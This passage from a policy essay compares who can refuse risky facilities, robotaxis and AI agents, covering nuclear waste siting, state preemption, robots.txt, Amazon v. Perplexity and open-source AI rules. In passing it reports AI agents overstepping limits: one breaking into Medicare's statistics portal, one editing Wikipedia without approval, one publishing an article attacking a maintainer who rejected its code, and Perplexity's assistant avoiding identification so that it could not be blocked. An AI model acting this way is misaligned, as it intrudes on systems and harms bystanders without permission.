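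The Nation attached conditions to its agreement, including its own assessment of the project alongside the national regulator's. Ignace's consent is harder to interpret because the site is about 40 kilometres away, outside the town's boundaries, and the town stands to receive about C$170 million over 80 years. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because NWMO had not treated it as a host. Even in a careful process, someone has to decide whose agreement counts, and the people left out will object.

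These successes came in places that already had reactors. Östhammar and Eurajoki had lived with them for years and depended on them for jobs and taxes, while Storuman and Malå had no such history and refused. A veto may therefore have worked partly by directing companies to places already inclined to accept. That is still useful, provided those places accept because they trust the technology and not because they can't afford to refuse.

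### New Jersey's duty to refuse

New Jersey gives the decision to a state agency. Its environmental justice law, which the governor signed in September 2020, covers eight kinds of facility, including incinerators, landfills, scrap metal yards and large sources of air pollution. It protects "overburdened communities", which are census block groups that meet at least one of these conditions:

- at least 35% of households have low incomes;
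- at least 40% of residents belong to a racial or ethnic minority or a state-recognised tribe;
- at least 40% of households have limited English.

A company that wants to build in such an area must report on the pollution and other burdens already there and hold a public hearing. If a new facility would leave residents with a disproportionate burden, the state must refuse the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community. Under the rules, which took effect in April 2023, the state can't count jobs or other economic benefits as a compelling public interest. For an expansion or the renewal of a major air permit, the state can impose conditions but can't refuse the permit on these grounds.

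The rule deals with a weakness of local vetoes, since residents don't have to organise or turn down money they need. But a community that wanted a plant could not simply waive it.

There are few results so far. In the best-known early decision, in July 2024, the state allowed a sewage authority to build a gas-fired backup power plant in Newark's Ironbound, a heavily polluted district where residents had fought the plan, but limited when the plant could run. Companies may also have dropped plans they expected the state to reject, which a list of refusals would not include. A proper evaluation would compare applications before and after the law, in overburdened areas and elsewhere, and track whether rejected projects moved.

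### Does refusal remove the risk?

Refusing a risk sometimes only moves it elsewhere. In the 1980s New Jersey stopped accepting incinerator ash from Philadelphia. In 1986 a contractor loaded about 14,000 tons of it onto a ship, the *Khian Sea*, which several countries turned away. In January 1988 the crew left about 4,000 tons of the ash, described as fertiliser, on a beach in Haiti, and later dumped the rest at sea.

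Car batteries provide better evidence than a single ship. The economists Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that after the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, American companies sent more used batteries to Mexico for recycling, and more babies with low birth weight were born close to the Mexican plants than slightly farther away. The cause was a national rule, but a local veto would work the same way if it raised costs in one place and left a cheaper, less protected place open.

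Refusal can also leave the risk where it was. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that more than 86,000 tons of American nuclear waste sit at 85 interim storage sites. People living near these sites never agreed to keep the waste indefinitely, and Nevada's success in refusing a permanent repository prolonged their exposure to the risk.

Switzerland comes closest to waste moving to people who are less able to refuse it. After the 2002 vote, Nagra's president told Swissinfo that he hoped parliament would remove the cantons' veto, and parliament did so in 2003. When Nidwalden voted again in 2011, nearly 80% were opposed, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*, but the result was no longer binding. In 2022 Nagra chose Nördlich Lägern, near the German border, where local opposition had been milder than in the other shortlisted areas.

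Nagra says it chose the site for its geology, and good evidence supports this. *Safety and participation* (Emmenegger, 2026) describes how Nagra had tried to drop the area years earlier and the nuclear safety regulator made it keep looking there. Residents did lose the veto, but the record does not show that Nagra chose the area because they were easy to overrule.

Switzerland replaced the veto with regional conferences of about 100 members, including people from nearby German towns. Emmenegger reports that members had real influence over the surface buildings, while experts kept control of safety questions. Swissinfo found that the project's critics had often got their suggestions adopted, though one of them, a retired computer scientist, still said that democracy had been "cancelled". Opponents can still force a national referendum, but most voters will live elsewhere.

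Refusal can reduce the total risk when it makes waste expensive to produce. Massachusetts never got its new plants, and it displaced risk by sending much of its hazardous waste to other states. But in 1989 it passed a law that made companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. By the end of the 1990s, companies covered by the law had cut their toxic by-products by about half, after adjusting for changes in production. The lack of local disposal sites may have encouraged this, though the planning law probably did more.

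When a site refuses agents, their errands could be dropped or move to other sites. Suppose ten booking sites each receive 100 agent errands a day, and five of them shut agents out. If users give up on 60% of the blocked errands and their agents take the other 40% to the open sites, total traffic falls from 1,000 errands to 700, but each open site now gets 140. If harm rises in proportion to traffic, the public as a whole is safer, but the customers of the open sites are worse off. Those customers would be at even greater risk if the sites able to refuse were also the best protected. Nobody has measured how often blocked errands move.

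### Which conditions could hold for agents

Communities that willingly accepted a site could usually withdraw, had information from someone besides the developer, and joined the process before the developer had chosen a location. Negotiators also generally dealt with safety before agreeing on money. There are too few cases to separate the effects of these four conditions from one another, or from the effect of high trust in government in the Nordic countries. All four could apply to a robotaxi depot much as they do to a waste site, since a depot also has neighbours and a planning application, but software agents need a different version of each.

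Communities could have more power to withdraw their consent to AI agents than they had with nuclear waste. Östhammar can't realistically send the waste back once it is underground, so its most important chance to refuse came before construction. A booking site could admit agents for three months, then let its members vote on whether to renew based on what had happened to their bookings. A vote against renewal would only protect members from agents that respect it.

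Communities need money to get independent information. In Sweden, a fund financed by fees on nuclear power paid for municipalities to hire experts and, for some years, for environmental groups to examine the plans. Critics argued that the copper canisters for the waste might corrode, and in 2018 a court advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB had resolved those doubts. SKB supplied more evidence, and the government approved the repository in 2022. In *Consent Based Siting and Success Stories* (2025), the American campaign group Beyond Nuclear likewise says Congress should give candidate communities the resources to take part.

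A gym can't hire specialists to test every agent, but a fee on developers could fund one testing body for many small sites. The body would have to work quickly, because developers release new models every few months, whereas Swedish critics had years to examine one canister design. It would have to repeat a standard set of tests on each version, such as whether an agent cancels a stranger's booking when that is the easiest way to finish its task.

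Early entry is the hardest condition to transfer to AI agents. Ignace had 14 years between volunteering and selection, and everyone knew roughly where the repository might go. A software agent, however, chooses which websites to visit during a task. People could instead join the decision before a developer lets its agents take a new type of action, such as cancelling reservations or sending payments. Representatives of booking-site customers could then argue about cancellations without knowing which site an agent would visit.

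It should be easier to settle safety before discussing money. Kunreuther and colleagues recommended strict federal standards and local control over how the Nevada repository would operate, because payments had had so little effect. Beyond Nuclear also wants safety standards in place before any search begins. Payment can then be offered without offending everyone. In gfs.bern's survey for Nagra, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% of Swiss respondents accepted a reward for the host region as long as it wasn't excessive. Calls for payment have grown louder since Nagra chose its site, according to *Strahlende Altlasten*, a September 2026 report in the German newspaper Schwarzwälder Bote.

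A site could publish the safeguards it requires of AI agents and charge every agent that meets them the same fee. Customers would then have no reason to suspect that one agent was paying more because it was more dangerous. At one cent a visit and 1,000 visits a day, the site would collect $3,650 a year, or 73 cents for each of 5,000 customers. The customers would probably gain more if the site spent the money on protecting their bookings than if it divided the money among them.

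## Who can refuse an AI agent today

Preemption, in which a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate, decides most disputes about which towns can refuse driverless cars. Many American cities have never had the power to refuse robotaxis. Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden could at least block a nuclear waste site until the national parliament abolished the cantons' veto.

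### Cities and the states above them

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Cities can only comment on these decisions. In August 2023, San Francisco officials asked the commission to hold Cruise and Waymo back, partly because the cars had got in firefighters' way. The commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge fares around the clock. San Francisco asked it to reconsider and then went to court, but neither stopped the service. A 2024 bill to let California cities set their own rules failed.

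California has since given local officials some narrower powers. Since July 2026, emergency crews can mark off an area electronically, and a company's cars have two minutes to leave it or turn away. Police can also report a driverless car's traffic violations to the state.

Texas went further in 2017, when it barred cities and other local bodies from regulating self-driving cars. After Waymo's cars passed stopped buses, the Austin school district could therefore ask the company to keep them away from its schools, but could not require it to.

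Where a state hasn't legalised driverless taxis, companies need its permission to run them. Massachusetts governor Maura Healey had planned to grant it in an economic development bill. Her office dropped the provision in spring 2026 after a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers objected, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the Boston Globe. Boston's council has debated requiring a person in every car. In neighbouring Cambridge, groups warned a committee in October about safety as well as jobs, according to *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026). Neither city needs its own ban while the state withholds permission.

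New York City has unusually strong power to refuse autonomous cars, because a company needs both city and state approval to test them there. Waymo went through that process. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that Tesla put its Cybercabs on the streets without telling the city's transportation department. The Cybercabs in New York have a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat, so the city doesn't count them as autonomous. Tesla therefore needs no permit, and the city can't use the approval process to refuse the cars.

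New York's refusal is also under pressure. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising robotaxis outside the city, but she withdrew the plan the next month. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) credits the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions with keeping the company out. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying the state in the first half of the year, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026), but most of that apparently went on Uber's campaign to change car insurance. In September a group backed by Waymo began campaigning for legalisation on road-safety grounds, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026).

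As of early 2026, Washington, D.C., had not authorised driverless taxis, though Waymo hoped to open there that year. The District has less power to refuse them than a state would, because Congress can overturn its laws.

Minneapolis has room to act on driverless taxis, but its leaders have not agreed on what to do. The city council passed an ordinance requiring human monitors in the taxis, which would come close to a ban because companies would no longer save on drivers. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). On 15 October the council failed to override the veto, and the ordinance's backers said they would try again (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

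Cities have more control over sidewalks than over airspace. In 2017 San Francisco limited each company to three delivery robots and the whole city to nine. Toronto banned them from sidewalks in 2021. But Pennsylvania classified delivery robots as pedestrians in 2020 and restricted how its municipalities could regulate them. American cities can use zoning to influence where a drone company puts its base, but the federal government controls the airspace.

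### Bills that would move the decision to Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill, might override the refusals in Massachusetts and New York. It would set national safety standards for self-driving cars and preempt state laws on them. An industry group that includes Waymo supports the bill, and unions oppose it (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

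The bill would replace state rules with a requirement that each manufacturer keep a "safety case", a documented argument, with evidence, that its cars are safe. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup* (2026) lists what the safety case must cover, including obedience to local traffic laws. So a town could still set a speed limit and expect the cars to obey it.

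A single national test could be stricter than any test a town could run, but if it were weak, the town would have no other protection. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the House that some proposals before it would eliminate state and local protections for road users.

Legislation on driverless trucks is further along. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, passed its House committee 62 to 2 in May. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), it would confirm that federal preemption of state truck-safety laws also covers driverless trucks. The bill would require a human on board when the vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children, a condition a worried town might have asked for. Campaigners want House Democrats, who made gains in the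 November midterms, to start the bill over. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, has said he won't, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

A draft federal bill from June would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

### Website owners

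Websites usually refuse automated visitors with a text file called robots.txt. The owner lists programs by name and the pages each should avoid, and a program that follows the convention reads the file before anything else. Nothing enforces these rules, and the published standard states that they are not a form of access control.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt files rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% by mid-2025. TollBit profits from publishers' worry about bots. Its figures cover only its own customers and combine crawlers that collect pages in bulk with programs that fetch a single page at a user's request. Google and Perplexity both state that their user-requested fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, because they consider the user to be the one visiting the page. If websites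 and courts accept that reasoning, robots.txt will hardly apply to agents.

Even a file that most agents obey protects people less than it seems to, because the agents that obey are probably the more careful ones. Suppose a site gets 1,000 agent visits a day, 870 of them by agents that would respect a refusal. If those agents harm another customer once in 100,000 visits and the others do so once in 10,000, a file refusing all agents would cut visits by 87% but expected harm by only about 40%.

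Owners can also block agents technically, by turning away visitors that identify themselves as agents, refusing connections from known data centres, or setting puzzles that are hard for software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in 2025. These methods are least effective against an agent that runs inside the user's own browser, because its requests look like the user's.

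The owner can forbid agents in the terms of use. This contract binds people who accept it, and the owner can close their accounts, but it does nothing against an agent whose user never signed up.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sought a court order to enforce its refusal of an AI agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not permit this. Perplexity went ahead, and chose not to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon detect when a customer had switched the Assistant on and block it.

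On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case. Power had users' permission to send messages through Facebook but carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. On that reading, an agent needs the website's permission as well as the customer's.

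The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. The opinion, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, depends on who "accesses" a computer. The federal hacking law punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and the Supreme Court has read access to mean entering the system. Comet runs on the customer's machine and fetches Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. Software isn't a person under the law, so the customer is the one who enters Amazon's computers. The claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason. Judge Milan Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

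Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its bid to block Perplexity's AI tool, which it called "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order in a case that is still going, and Amazon can still rely on its terms of service. The judges expressly left open claims outside the hacking laws, and they did not decide whether a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. A website owner seems to have a stronger case against an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the site from there. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore applies the ruling only to agents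 on the shopper's own machine.

Whether a website should have this power is disputed. Amazon launched its own AI shopping products in 2025, and Perplexity said the suit was an attempt to suppress a rival that undercut Amazon's advertising. While the appeal was pending, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned that a platform's veto could limit consumer choice and protect the platform's advertising revenue, according to PYMNTS in *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, also opposed Amazon's reading of the law.

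Amazon's evidence of harm didn't help its case. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but that is a risk customers can choose to take. Its expert described security dangers, yet only one example involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

But the same rule also covers small sites, such as a gym's, that have no advertising business to protect. A better rule would separate what an agent does to its own user's account from what it does to anyone else's. Site owners would have to let a customer's agent do whatever the customer could do by hand, and could refuse anything beyond that. This would work only if agents identified themselves, which Perplexity declined to do.

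### Volunteer projects

Wikipedia has required approval for automated editing since long before AI agents. The operator describes what the program will do, other editors discuss it, and a trial usually follows. The agent called Tom did not have this approval when editors banned it. In March 2026, the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions such as light copy-editing of an editor's own text.

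Open-source software projects have different rules on AI contributions. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the emulator QEMU banned them in 2025. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, allows AI help if a person has reviewed the result and can answer for it, but bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. Matplotlib also requires a human who understands the change. The article attacking Scott Shambaugh was a response to his rejecting an agent's code there.

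These refusals work quite well, because nothing enters the project until a maintainer accepts it. But someone has to spend time reading a contribution before rejecting it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in 2025 that each security report took three or four people half an hour or more, and that only about 5% of that year's reports had found a real vulnerability. At three people and half an hour each, 100 reports take 150 hours of work and uncover about five real vulnerabilities, or about 30 hours for each one. Stenberg attributed only about a fifth of the reports to AI. Curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

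Better agents will probably send better reports, but reading many good reports also takes time. In February 2026 GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, added a setting that lets maintainers accept code proposals only from existing collaborators. This saves maintainers reading time but also shuts out the newcomers volunteer projects depend on.

### National governments

The most forceful refusal of an AI system so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice, and notes that an executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

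Nobody at risk from the models had a part in the decisions on their withdrawal and return. Congress exempted export controls from most public consultation requirements and most court review, so there was no hearing where a hospital or a gym could ask for the withdrawal or users could object to it. Outsiders couldn't contest the return either. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

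A government can refuse more openly than that. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which any resident can complain to, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI added measures including a form Europeans could use to object to training on their data. The authority was enforcing residents' own right, though without asking them to vote, and some of the remedy went to them directly.

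### What one person could have refused

The customer who lost a place in the Melbourne queue had little power to refuse the agent. The gym ran the booking system, and the man using the agent did not ask anyone's permission. Leaving the gym would have meant giving up the classes, and the customer had no reason to leave before learning about the agent.

Patients have even less choice. Australians can delete their My Health Record, an online summary of their medical history, but they can't withdraw the claims data that Medicare needs to pay their doctors. The agent that broke into Medicare's statistics portal apparently saw no patient records. If it had, the affected patients could not have moved their records elsewhere or insisted on better security.

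European data protection law gives individuals a right to object to some uses of their data, and a right not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by machine. Both rights apply to organisations that decide how to use the data. They can sometimes stop a clinic from giving a patient's file to its own agent, but an intruding agent can take the file without the clinic's permission.

Individuals can effectively veto an AI agent in one ordinary case. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, so a participant can refuse to let an AI notetaker record a call. This veto works because few people are involved, they are all present, and they can see the one thing the software does.

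### Ownership, exposure and organisation

| Holder | What the power rests on | Who bears risk without holding it |
|---|---|---|
| American states | Authority over road traffic | Towns that disagree with the state |
| Website owners | Control of the server, plus contract | Customers and people named in the records |
| Volunteer projects | Control over what enters the project | Readers and users of the software |
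| Federal government | Export controls and power to preempt | Nearly everyone else |
| Individuals | A few consent laws | Anyone the agent reaches through somebody else's system |

Ownership and legal authority explain most of this pattern. The owner of a booking site can refuse or admit an agent on behalf of 5,000 customers, who have no say unless the owner gives them one. Even an owner may lack the legal authority to keep an agent out. Amazon had lawyers and engineers and directly warned the company behind one shopping assistant, but still couldn't keep the assistant out by law. The moderators of a small German wiki could only delete content.

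Volunteer projects come closest to giving the people who bear the risks of AI agents the power to refuse them. The people who clean up after bad contributions largely write the rules, and several projects' rules reflect this by allowing AI help only if a human takes responsibility for it. But even in these projects, people who only read the articles or run the software have no vote.

Drivers kept robotaxis out of Massachusetts even though they don't own the streets. They mainly fear losing work, a harm that crash statistics don't measure, and they won because 70,000 people in one occupation can organise and vote. Pedestrians are far more numerous and more exposed to the cars themselves, but no union bargains for them. They may or may not have wanted the cars kept out of Massachusetts, and in Texas the cars are on the streets.
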